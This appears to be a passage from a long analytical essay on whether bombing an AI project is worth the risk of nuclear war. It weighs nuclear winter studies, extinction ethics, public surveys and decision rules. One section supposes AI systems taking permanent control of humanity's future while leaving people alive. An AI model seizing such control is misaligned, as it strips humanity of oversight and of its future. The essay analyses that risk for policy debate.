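The largest risk of war worth taking in a strike is proportional to LA / LN, the badness of an AI catastrophe divided by the badness of a nuclear war. Many of the earlier examples set this ratio at 1.6 by assuming that an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive and a nuclear war would kill 5 billion. The ratio could be much higher, either because the war would kill fewer people or because extinction is much worse than the deaths of everyone now living.

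### Famine after a nuclear war

The 5 billion figure comes from Xia and colleagues (2022), who estimated how many people would run out of food after a nuclear war. In their six scenarios, burning cities put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. No rain falls there to wash the soot out, so it spreads around the world and blocks sunlight for years.

They ran each amount of soot through a climate model, then used the resulting temperature, rainfall and sunlight in models of maize, rice, soybeans, wheat and ocean fish. They assumed that countries stop trading food, that people eat all stored food in the first year, and that half the grain normally fed to animals goes to people. In the worst scenario, the air over cropland cools by almost 15°C, and calories from crops fall by around 90 per cent three to four years after the war.

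| War | Weapons | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food after two years | Extinction compared with the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smallest | 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million | 24 times as bad |
| India and Pakistan, medium | 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million | 7 times |
| India and Pakistan, largest | 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 2.5 times |
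| United States and Russia | 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.2 times |

The last column divides the population figure used for 2010, 6.7 billion, by the sum of the two death figures. It counts only people alive at the time, and it may count some deaths twice, because the famine estimate does not subtract people the bombs have already killed. On these assumptions, a US-Russian war today would kill 80 to 85 per cent of humanity, or at least 6.4 billion people, so 1.6 is slightly too high.

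The number of famine deaths depends heavily on how people respond. Even after the largest war between India and Pakistan, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to animals, wasted nothing at home and shared food equally around the world. Jehn (2026), in *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system*, cites research suggesting that continued trade, food aid and rapid adaptation could prevent many or even all of the famine deaths. People could move crops to warmer regions, farm seaweed or grow protein in bioreactors.

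Jehn thinks the main obstacles are political. Governments restricted rice exports during the much milder food crisis of 2007 and 2008, and almost nobody has studied how to keep trade going after a nuclear war. Xia and colleagues also left out factors that would make matters worse, such as fuel and fertiliser shortages. Other harms would be smaller but last longer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates that ozone damage from even a regional war would cause thousands of extra skin-cancer deaths in the United States, China and Russia, with effects lasting a century.

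### How much soot would rise

All these famine estimates assume that the soot rises high enough. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, doubted that it would. They worked at Los Alamos, one of the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, and simulated a war with 100 small bombs, like the smallest in the table. The simulated fires made about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, but nearly all of it stayed below 12 kilometres, where the weather soon removes it. None of their simulations produced a nuclear winter.

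When they instead started their climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot already 9 to 13 kilometres up, the world cooled about as much as in earlier studies. So the two groups mostly agree about how soot affects the climate but disagree about the fires. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) likewise attributes the groups' opposite conclusions to how they model the soot and the type of fire.

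The climate scientist Alan Robock and his colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had assumed too little fuel and too much wind, stopped the simulation too early, and left out the heat a smoke plume gains as its water vapour condenses into cloud. In its *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, the team said that its winds were too light to prevent a firestorm and added simulations with more fuel, but accepted that the point about heat needed more work. Tarshish and Romps (2022) later found that this heat makes a large difference, and that simulations of dry air should not be used to judge how high the soot would go.

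*Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman et al., 2020) found that the climate effects depend heavily on how much fuel burns. When the simulated fires burned 1 gram of fuel per square centimetre of city, the soot soon fell out of the air and had no effect on the global climate. At 16 grams, with 100 firestorms at once, the soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the Earth's surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier simulations. Nobody knows how well modern cities would burn.

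The scientists' employers may also influence their conclusions. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally predict severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories do not. The laboratories benefit from a policy that treats nuclear weapons as usable, and many civilian researchers believe their work weakens the case for a first strike. Both sides' results are hard to check. According to Jehn, the Los Alamos data and code are not easily available, and many studies that predict severe effects rely on the same few simulations.

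Congress asked the US National Academies to review the evidence. Their report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), found that the uncertainties accumulate at each step from the explosions to the famine, and called for a systematic comparison of different models. It did no modelling of its own and did not settle the dispute. The largest war it considered plausible involves 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the US-Russian war in the table, partly because it assumed that each country would use only half its weapons. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

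The Los Alamos simulations did not test whether a US-Russian war would cause nuclear winter. If it did not, the explosions and fallout would kill 150 to 450 million people, according to an estimate cited in *Is nuclear deterrence worth extinction risk?* (Kidd 2021). Extinction would then be 18 to 53 times as bad, even counting only people alive today. The actual ratio would be lower, because many more people would die as trade and medical care broke down.

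LN also has to match the kind of war whose probability we are estimating. The middle guess of a 7 per cent chance that a strike leads to nuclear war covers any nuclear exchange, even one involving a few weapons. Suppose that 10 per cent of such exchanges kill 5 billion people, 30 per cent kill 500 million and the rest kill 10 million. The average exchange then kills about 660 million people, so extinction is 12 times as bad. Combining the probability of any exchange with the deaths from the worst kind greatly overstates the danger of a strike.

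### Whether humanity would recover

In *Extinction of the human species*, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) think a nuclear war is unlikely to kill everyone directly but would leave humanity much less able to deal with other threats. Even in the worst case that Xia and colleagues modelled, Australia could feed a larger share of its people than most countries could, and New Zealand would also suffer less than most.

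Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit paper on catastrophes, has put the chance that nuclear weapons alone cause extinction this century at well below 0.1 per cent. Another writer in the same online debates put the yearly risk at about 6 in a trillion, while superforecasters' answers implied about 4 in a million. Critics replied that nobody can model nuclear war well enough to justify the lower figure. If there is even a 10 per cent chance that the true risk is at least 1 in 100,000, the overall estimate must be at least 1 in a million.

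The risk could also grow. The world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, down from over 70,000 at the Cold War peak. But Shulman calculates that the United States and China could build millions in about a decade if they spent the same share of national income on weapons as the United States did in the 1950s.

If 15 to 20 per cent of people survived the worst war in the table, 1.2 to 1.6 billion would be left, about as many as were alive in the second half of the nineteenth century. They would have books, tools and crops that people lacked then, so they could probably rebuild eventually. It is much harder to say whether the new society would be as good as the old one.

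### Parfit's three outcomes

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a bigger difference between peace and the first war than between the two wars. If only deaths matter, they are right, because the first war causes 99 per cent as many deaths as the second.

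Parfit thought the difference between a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone was much bigger than the difference between peace and the first war. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth may remain habitable for another billion years. The survivors of the smaller war could eventually rebuild, so nearly all of human history might still lie ahead, but none of it would happen if everyone died.

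Some philosophers reject this reasoning because they think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On such "person-affecting" views, people who never exist lose nothing by not existing. Extinction would still be terrible, but only because it would kill everyone alive. Parfit (2017) called these views deeply mistaken. He pointed out that, on these views, nobody would be doing anything wrong if everyone chose to have no children and human history ended.

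A supporter of a person-affecting view might accept this, since people freely ceasing to have children is very different from a machine killing them. Many people hold a view in between, giving future people some weight but less than existing people.

### Counting future people

Let N be the number of people alive now, D the number a war would kill, and F the number of people who would live in the future if there were neither a war nor an AI catastrophe. Let q be the share of the future's value that the war would destroy, by preventing a full recovery or leaving a permanently worse society. If an AI catastrophe means extinction, and every life counts equally, then

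LA / LN = (N + F) / (D + q × F)

Ignoring future people sets F at zero, which gives 8 / 5, or 1.6. The table uses the same N and D with various guesses for F and q. The largest value of F is 10¹⁶ future lives, a figure that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has called conservative. It is about a million times the number of people alive today.

| Future lives (F) | War does no lasting damage | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 10% |
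|---|---|---|---|---|
| None counted | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 100 billion | 22 | 21 | 18 | 7 |
| 10 trillion | 2,000 | 670 | 95 | 10 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2 million | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |

In the right-hand column, the ratio hardly changes as F rises from 10 trillion to 10¹⁶. Once F is large enough, deaths today barely affect the ratio, which settles at about 1 / q. A ratio in the thousands therefore requires both a long future and a war that does almost no lasting damage. If a nuclear war would ruin even 1 per cent of humanity's future, extinction is at most about 100 times as bad, however many people might live in that future.

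Hardly anyone has tried to estimate q, the share of the long-term future's value that a full-scale nuclear war would destroy. In two models from Denkenberger and colleagues (2022), it is 7 or 24 per cent. On these estimates, extinction would be only about 14 or 4 times as bad as nuclear war, though other people who study these risks think the models exaggerate the damage from war.

F is also very uncertain. Some other disaster might soon end humanity anyway, which would make F small. Counting each future person as a thousandth of a living person has the same effect as dividing F by a thousand. If someone expects the future to contain more misery than happiness, F counts against human survival, so the ratio could be lower than if they ignored the future altogether.

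### What the public thinks

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested Parfit's guess about most people's judgment. They changed his wording slightly, asking people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everyone. They chose 80 per cent to make recovery more believable. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order then had to say whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80 per cent dying or between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

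Of the 213 British participants who answered the basic version of this question, only 23 per cent chose the difference between 80 and 100 per cent. Other groups answered different versions. The percentages below show how many people in each group made the same choice.

| Version | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% |
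| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity will have a very long and happy future if it survives | 77% | 67% |

People were more likely to agree with Parfit when they thought less about the victims or more about the future, although the American result for sterilisation was not statistically significant. A sample of Oxford students gave similar answers to the public. Among the students, 37 per cent chose the final 20 per cent in the basic version and 77 per cent did so in the happy-future version.

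Anyone who thinks the first 80 per cent of deaths makes a bigger difference than the last 20 per cent must think extinction is less than twice as bad as a disaster that kills 80 per cent of people. About three quarters of the British participants therefore implied that LA / LN is below 2 for a disaster of that size. The others implied a ratio above 2, but the question did not measure how far above.

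Schubert and colleagues also recruited people who considered reducing the risk of human extinction the most important cause, and 24 of the 28 who answered the basic question chose the last 20 per cent. The sample was small, but it suggests that people who work on extinction risk start from a very different ratio than the public does, and a government would order a strike on the public's behalf. The public's answers may not be carefully considered, since many more people agreed with Parfit after a short reminder about the future.

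Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed 185 Americans and 143 Chinese people, whose countries would lead the coalition. About 70 per cent in each country said that extinction within the next century would be bad, and most of the rest said it would be neither good nor bad. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but thought it would have to be 30 per cent before preventing it became society's top priority. The Chinese medians were 15 and 40 per cent.

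In a later experiment, the researchers got Americans to lower this threshold by first asking them about a threat to a city of a million people. The median fell from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but this didn't raise the priority that participants gave extinction over healthcare, education and other ordinary concerns. So even if the coalition persuaded the public that extinction was likely and extremely bad, it might not persuade them to accept large sacrifices to prevent it.

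### AI catastrophes that leave people alive

In an AI catastrophe, AI systems could take permanent control of the future but leave people alive, perhaps in some comfort. If only people living now count, this outcome might be much less bad than a nuclear war.

Suppose half of AI catastrophes kill all 8 billion people and the other half leave everyone alive but make each life 10 per cent worse. The average loss is then equivalent to 4.4 billion deaths, or 0.88 times the loss from a nuclear war that kills 5 billion people. To be worthwhile, a strike would have to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by more than it increased the risk of such a war.

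Counting future people largely reverses this. If humanity never regained control, it might lose most of what it could have achieved, even if nobody died in the takeover. If the AI kept people alive in misery, the outcome could be even worse than extinction. Some philosophers would also consider whether the AI systems were conscious. A future full of happy machines might preserve some of the value that human extinction would otherwise destroy, while suffering machines would make the outcome worse.

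### Who builds AI after the war

A nuclear war might delay dangerous AI for decades by destroying chip factories. But many of the people working on AI safety would be dead or busy finding food, and the coalition that enforced the ban might no longer exist. The survivors could eventually build the same systems with no better idea of how to control them.

Shulman thinks that estimates of the chance of direct extinction miss most of the long-term danger from nuclear war. A war might wreck international cooperation and replace fairly free societies with harsher ones. It might also lead governments to release biological weapons. If powerful AI arrived soon afterwards, a dictator could use it to stay in power permanently.

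The same example doesn't fit the coalition's war very well, because China would be one of the attackers and probably a target. A war with Russia might leave no obvious winner, or leave power with countries that had stayed out of it. Shulman was answering a forum post, and its author also objected that there is very little research on how likely a permanent dictatorship is or how much it matters which country builds AI first.

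Still, even a small effect on the long-term future could greatly lower the ratio of extinction's badness to nuclear war's. Suppose a war raises the chance of permanent dictatorship from 20 to 30 per cent, and such a dictatorship would halve the value of the future. The war then destroys 5 per cent of the future's value on average, so extinction can be at most about 20 times as bad.

These effects are easy to count twice. If a war changes the chance that people lose control of AI, that change belongs in a1, the chance of an AI catastrophe after a strike. A permanent human dictatorship is not an AI catastrophe as defined here, so it belongs in q.

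### The benefits of AI

A strike might also prevent people from building a safe superintelligence. Everyone alive today will die eventually, and such a system might find ways to let them live much longer. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to "undergoing risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He considers only the interests of people who already exist, and finds that they should often accept even a high chance of catastrophe.

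In Bostrom's simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and a safe superintelligence would let them live for 1,400. If p is the chance that it kills everyone instead, building it raises their life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any p up to 97 per cent. This doesn't mean that a 97 per cent risk is acceptable. Bostrom adds more realistic models in which, for example, each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, and safety improves with time. In many of these, developers should move quickly until they can build AGI, then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

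In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones found that the extinction risk worth accepting for greater wealth depends heavily on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. In a simplified version of his reasoning, a year of life at today's income has a value of 6. If every doubling of income adds 0.69, making people 55 times richer brings the value to 10, and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is just worth taking. But if the first doubling adds 0.5 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, the value can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would justify a risk of only about 14 per cent. Jones found that people should accept more risk if AI also makes them live longer.

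These arguments are a problem for anyone who supports a strike but counts only present people. About 60 million people die each year. If a safe superintelligence would prevent nearly all of these deaths, delaying it by ten years would lead to about 600 million deaths, the same expected number as a 7.5 per cent risk of extinction. Assuming that superintelligence would prevent almost all deaths as soon as it arrived is very optimistic. But even if it prevented only a tenth as many, the delay would be as bad as a 0.75 percentage point increase in extinction risk, which would cancel most of the benefit of a strike that reduced the risk from AI by only 1 percentage point.

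The loss matters much less to someone who counts trillions of future people, because ten years is a tiny part of the future they hope to protect. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out this wider view, and Bostrom says one would have to consider other factors before deciding which timing is best overall. Häggström read the paper as mostly favouring rushing, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances.

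### The ratio a strike needs

If we ignore lost benefits, a strike is worth its risk when LA / LN is greater than the war risk it adds divided by the AI risk it removes. With the middle guess of 7 points of added war risk, LA / LN must be above 1.75 if the strike removes 4 points of AI risk, above 7 if it removes 1 point, and above 70 if it removes 0.1 points.

Two people could therefore agree about what the strike would do and still disagree about whether to order it. Someone who counts only present people and expects a severe nuclear winter might judge extinction 1.2 times as bad as nuclear war, and would want the strike to remove nearly 6 points of AI risk. Less than a hundredth of a point would be enough for someone who used a ratio of 1,000 because they count future people and think a war would do little lasting damage. Most British participants in Schubert's basic version implied a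 ratio below 2 for a war that killed 80 per cent of people. If the nuclear war were that deadly, the strike would have to remove more than 3.5 points of AI risk to be justified by their standards.

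## Whether a speculative risk can be weighed against a concrete one

Someone who distrusts the probabilities can reject the whole calculation, whatever ratio of losses it uses. They would argue that the coalition would be accepting a real danger of war to lower a probability that somebody made up. Nuclear weapons exist, they destroyed two cities in 1945, and about 2,000 test explosions have shown what they do. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and the probability that one would cause a catastrophe rests on argument.

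### Whether the AI numbers mean anything

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. One is to count similar past events, as car insurers do, but AI extinction has no close precedent. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it. Another is to derive the probability from a trusted theory. Astronomers can partly do this for asteroids, because they can estimate how often large ones hit from thousands of small impacts, and use physics to estimate how large one would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. No such theory exists for AI, so forecasters are left with personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call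 "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They argue that a good track record can't show whether a forecaster's estimates of extinction risk are trustworthy. A forecaster who always gives the true probability, except that she never goes below 1 per cent, would exaggerate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet to be 95 per cent sure of telling her apart from a perfect forecaster by their scores, you would need around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Someone could therefore be excellent at predicting elections and wildly wrong about extinction without anyone being able to tell from their scores.

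Narayanan and Kapoor also make an argument about legitimacy. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they can examine, so the burden of proof falls on whoever wants the restriction. They were discussing policies such as limiting the open release of AI models. If a guess about risk is too weak to justify those policies, it is surely too weak to justify bombing a nuclear power.

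Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that do some good even if the AI risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay replied that policies should also do well if the risk is high. The same reader pointed out that the two authors confidently expect restrictions on AI development to increase the danger, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event. Kraus likewise concludes that uncertainty can support either side.

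The coalition still has to choose even if it refuses to estimate the risks. If a strike adds 7 percentage points of war risk and extinction is 1.6 times as bad as the war, leaders who reject the strike to minimize expected deaths are implicitly assuming that it would remove less than about 4.4 points of AI risk. But they might have another reason to hold back. Governments have often been confident and wrong, so it is a sensible default for them not to start something that could kill billions unless they can show why they should. The default can't be absolute, because the evidence might arrive only with the catastrophe.

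### How much better the nuclear numbers are

Physicists can predict the blast from a warhead, but the coalition needs to know how likely a particular government is to fire one after losing a data centre, which is much harder to predict. Nobody has bombed a nuclear power's AI project before, and no theory reliably predicts what frightened leaders will do. The range of roughly 1 to 30 per cent for a nuclear exchange came from multiplying guesses.

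Estimates of the general risk of nuclear war vary widely too. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord's 5 per cent chance of a full-scale nuclear war in the next hundred years, and their own estimate is around 3 per cent. They also cite a combination of expert and superforecaster estimates that gives a 0.38 per cent chance per year of a nuclear war between the United States and Russia, or about 32 per cent over a century at a constant rate. Part of the gap arises because such a war could stay limited and so not count as full-scale. But Martin Hellman's estimate of the annual risk from crises like the Cuban missile crisis itself runs from 0.02 to 0.5 per cent, a 25-fold range.

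Shulman and Thornley describe the nuclear figures as difficult judgement calls and the AI figures as even more speculative, which seems right. Some informed people doubt that a superintelligence would kill anyone, but nobody doubts that a large nuclear war would kill hundreds of millions. The difference is one of degree, though, and it is much smaller for estimates of how likely a strike is to lead to war than for estimates of the damage a war would do.

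In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) suggests a way to record how much of an estimate is ignorance. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn calls the evidence for a star "Belief" (1/6, for the one star you have seen) and everything not ruled out "Plausibility" (4/6, because the three unseen sides could also have stars). If you had to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

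Two experts could both put the chance of AI extinction at 25 per cent and mean different things. One might consider the evidence complete, and assign 25 per cent to extinction and 75 per cent against it. The other might assign 0.1 per cent to extinction, 0.3 per cent against it and 99.6 per cent to ignorance. For the second expert, extinction has a Belief of 0.1 per cent and a Plausibility of 99.7 per cent.

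It would help the coalition's leaders to know which kind of 25 per cent they were hearing, and whether estimates of the risk of war were of the same kind. But knowing this wouldn't tell them what to do. Someone who acts on Belief would ignore the second expert, while someone who acts on Plausibility might bomb the building. Lohn acknowledges that high ignorance may produce alarming Plausibility figures, which may encourage more aggressive policies.

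Comparing two disasters may also change how people feel about them. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) describes survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which comparison was one of several psychological effects that increased support for nuclear strikes. People who opposed nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the projected deaths of American troops rose. The experiments tested support for deliberate nuclear strikes, not for a conventional strike that might provoke one. Still, having just read about extinction may make it too easy for an official to contemplate nuclear war.

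Numbers seem to have a more mixed effect. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested the common worry that quantified judgements create an illusion of rigour. National security professionals who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions, and keener to gather more information, than those who received vague words. But people who had to produce the numbers themselves became more overconfident. This suggests that the people who estimate the risks of a strike should not also decide whether to launch it.

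### Pascal's mugging

Even someone who accepts the estimates may distrust expected-value reasoning when the probabilities are tiny. Yudkowsky named this problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In a short dialogue Bostrom published in 2009, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a magical reward the next day. Pascal is almost sure the man is lying, but he admits there is a tiny chance that the offer is real. The mugger then promises a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

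Decision theorists call a view fanatical if it always allows this, so that for any certain good, however great, some tiny chance of a vast enough prize is better. Hayden Wilkinson argues for such a view in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), partly through a series of small steps. Suppose you could save a million lives for certain. A 90 per cent chance of saving ten million seems better, and an 81 per cent chance of saving a hundred million seems better still. If you keep cutting the chance by a tenth and multiplying the lives by ten, the chance falls to about one in a million after 131 steps. If each step is an improvement, and improvements add up, that gamble is better than saving a million lives for certain. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either deny that improvements add up or say at which step the slightly smaller chance outweighs the tenfold gain.

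Some critics, such as Bradley Monton, would ignore probabilities below a certain threshold. This avoids Pascal's mugging, but a government that ignored every one-in-a-million risk could take a million independent ones, which together carry a 63 per cent chance of at least one disaster. Others limit how good or bad an outcome can be. Near that limit, saving trillions more lives is worth almost no extra risk, which many people find just as hard to accept. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas argue that every solution has some consequence that is similarly hard to accept.

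How far this applies to the strike depends on how dangerous the holdout's project is. In the table, the strike removes a fifth of that danger, as in the earlier example, and raises the risk of war by 7 points.

| Danger from the project | AI risk removed | How many times as bad as the war extinction must be |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 points | 3.5 |
| 1% | 0.2 points | 35 |
| One in a million | 0.00002 points | 350,000 |

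If the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent, the case for a strike is not fanatical, because the strike would have a one-in-fifty chance of preventing the catastrophe and people buy insurance against much less likely events. The strike might still be a bad idea. To justify it, the catastrophe would have to be at least 3.5 times as bad as the war, which is possible only if the war is less deadly than the worst forecasts or if we give some weight to future people.

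At 1 per cent, a one-in-five-hundred chance of success is still an ordinary probability, but on average the strike would start 35 nuclear wars for every catastrophe it prevented. Someone who counts only living people could accept that ratio only if most of the wars were small. Anyone else would have to justify the strike by its benefit to future generations, and assume that the war would do them little lasting harm.

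At a probability of one in a million, strikes would cause 350,000 wars for every catastrophe they prevented, and only an astronomical number of future lives could justify them. The charge is fair here against anyone who defends the strike by saying that even the slightest chance of extinction is too much, though not against Yudkowsky, who thinks doom is close to certain. It can also apply to opponents, such as someone who refused every strike because of a one-in-a-million chance that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

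Doubts about the estimates don't by themselves lower the estimated danger to one in a million. If you give a 10 per cent chance to a view on which the danger is 20 per cent, and 90 per cent to one on which it is negligible, your overall estimate is 2 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that this only measures how far you trust each camp. But to get below one in a million, you would need to be extremely sure that the worried camp is wrong, and Narayanan and Kapoor present their case as one about missing evidence.

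### Doing without astronomical stakes

Shulman and Thornley show how much a government can justify doing to prevent catastrophe without counting future generations. They reject the argument from future generations as a basis for public policy because governments that followed it would demand extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, and voters would not accept that.

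"How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?" uses ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Combining Ord's figures for nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI gives at least a 17 per cent chance of a global catastrophe within a century, or about 1.85 per cent per decade at a constant rate. On those figures, the average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million. At $10 million per death, cutting the chance of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points would be worth about $1.9 trillion to Americans alone.

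This is a strong argument for spending money on safety but a much weaker one for a strike, because the main downside of a strike is a risk to the same lives, valued at the same amount. If the war would kill 80 per cent of Americans, extinction is only 1.25 times as bad for them, so a strike that adds 7 percentage points of war risk has to remove more than 5.6 points of AI risk. A national analysis would also leave out the people who starved in other countries. This matters little when a government is buying vaccines, but a lot when it is deciding whether to risk nuclear war.

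The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that the stakes are astronomical, even if future people count as much as present people. His *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023) uses a simple model in which humanity faces the same chance of extinction every century. If that chance is 20 per cent, humanity can expect to last about four more centuries (0.8 / 0.2 = 4). Removing all of this century's risk raises that to five, and the gain is exactly one century however high the risk was.

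If humanity lasts four more centuries and 10 billion people are born in each, the future holds 40 billion lives. Extinction would then be at most about ten times as bad as a war that killed 5 billion of the 8 billion people now alive. So someone who thinks the world is very dangerous and will stay that way has less reason to make sacrifices for the distant future than an optimist does. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that most of the danger comes from AI and would end once people learned to control it, leaving a very long future to protect. That may be true, but the huge ratio would then depend on another forecast, of how safe the world would be after people solved alignment.

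### Other rules for choosing

The economist Frank Knight distinguished in 1921 between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. *‘We simply do not know’* applies his distinction to regulators who can list the possible outcomes of a decision but can't give their probabilities. Stefánsson argues in *Catastrophic Risk* that the rational response depends partly on how severe the uncertainty is. A decision-maker may have numerical probabilities, know only which outcomes are more likely than others, or lack even that ranking.

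Suppose that leaving the data centre alone carries a 20 per cent chance of AI catastrophe and no risk of war. A strike adds a 7 per cent chance of nuclear war and lowers the chance of AI catastrophe to 16 per cent in one version and 10 per cent in a more favourable one. The table applies five rules to both versions, treating AI catastrophe as extinction and the two disasters as independent.

| Rule | Strike lowers AI risk to 16% | Strike lowers AI risk to 10% |
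|---|---|---|
| Expected value | Strike if extinction is over 1.75 times as bad as the war | Strike |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie |
| Precaution | Points both ways | Points both ways |
| Kavka's disaster avoidance | Don't strike | Strike |
| McMahan's rule | No support for striking | Strike |

Maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, is not much use to a government because it is so sensitive to remote possibilities. Extinction is the worst possible outcome of every option the coalition has, so maximin can't rank them. If a strike made extinction impossible, maximin would favour it even if the strike were certain to start a nuclear war and the AI had only a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. But if that war had even the slightest chance of causing extinction, the options would be tied again.

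Under the version of the precautionary principle in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments should not postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage just because they lack full scientific certainty. This principle can be used to argue both for stopping the training run and against bombing to stop it, because a nuclear war would also be serious and irreversible, and nobody is certain that a strike would start one.

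Stricter wording of the precautionary principle may not solve this. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves that two plausible versions of the principle are hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Defenders have replied that the principle is meant for cases where probabilities are unknown or values can't be compared, but Stewart shows in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* that similar problems arise in those cases too.

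Gregory Kavka designed his Disaster Avoidance Principle for a problem much like the coalition's. In *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987), he asks whether a superpower should keep nuclear weapons to deter its rival or give them up unilaterally. He thought nuclear war would be a worse disaster than domination by the rival, but that deterrence was less likely to lead to war than disarmament was to lead to domination. He thought neither expected value nor maximin handled this choice well. McMahan's *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations* (1986) quotes the principle from an earlier paper by Kavka. Under this principle, if the chooser can rank the probabilities and the outcomes but has no reliable figures for either, it is rational to minimise the probability that any disaster happens. Kavka concluded that this favoured deterrence.

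Under Kavka's rule, the coalition should not strike in the less favourable version of its choice, because striking raises the total chance of disaster from 20 to about 22 per cent. It should strike in the more favourable version, because striking lowers the total to about 16 per cent. Elga et al. (2025) study a related task, in which people divide a budget between several dangers to maximise their chance of surviving all of them. The best division depends on both the size of each danger and how far spending can reduce it, and people's actual choices differ from this division.

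McMahan noticed a flaw in Kavka's principle. It is meant for people who can only rank the probabilities of disasters, but a ranking often doesn't show which option has the lower total probability of disaster. In both versions of the coalition's choice, the most likely disaster is AI catastrophe without a strike, followed by AI catastrophe after a strike, war after a strike, and war without one. Yet the principle gives opposite answers in the two versions, so the coalition would need numerical probabilities to apply it.

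The principle also ignores how bad each disaster is once both count as disasters. By that standard, a 20 per cent chance of extinction is better than a 21 per cent chance of a war that kills ten million people. McMahan's own rule avoids this. He favours a policy that makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad one more likely, provided that the increase isn't significantly greater than the reduction and the policy has no other serious drawbacks. For him nuclear war was the very bad outcome, largely because it threatened future generations, and he used the rule to argue for American nuclear disarmament. In the AI case nuclear war becomes the lesser disaster, and the same reasoning supports a strike that cuts AI risk by 10 percentage points and raises war risk by 7, but not one that cuts AI risk by only 4 for the same increase in war risk.

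Kavka's rule is still a useful check on the expected-value calculation. If a strike reduces the probability of extinction from AI by more than it raises the probability of nuclear war, it is worthwhile for anyone who thinks extinction is at least as bad as nuclear war, however little they care about future generations. If the reduction is smaller than the increase, the case for the strike depends on how much worse extinction is than nuclear war, and its supporters should acknowledge that they are relying on a contested judgment.

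### The preventive-war debate of 1945 to 1950

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had atomic bombs. Some people thought that the Soviet Union would soon build its own, that a far worse war would follow, and that the West should act before then. They too were weighing a war they could picture against a future catastrophe they expected on the basis of argument.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell was the most prominent of them, though writers disagree about what he proposed. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, finds that he never publicly called for an unconditional attack. Between 1945 and 1947 he wanted the West to threaten war unless the Soviet Union accepted international control of atomic energy, and he expected the threat to work. In a letter of September 1945 he wrote that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war on Russia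 within two years. Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed pressuring the Soviet Union to accept such controls.

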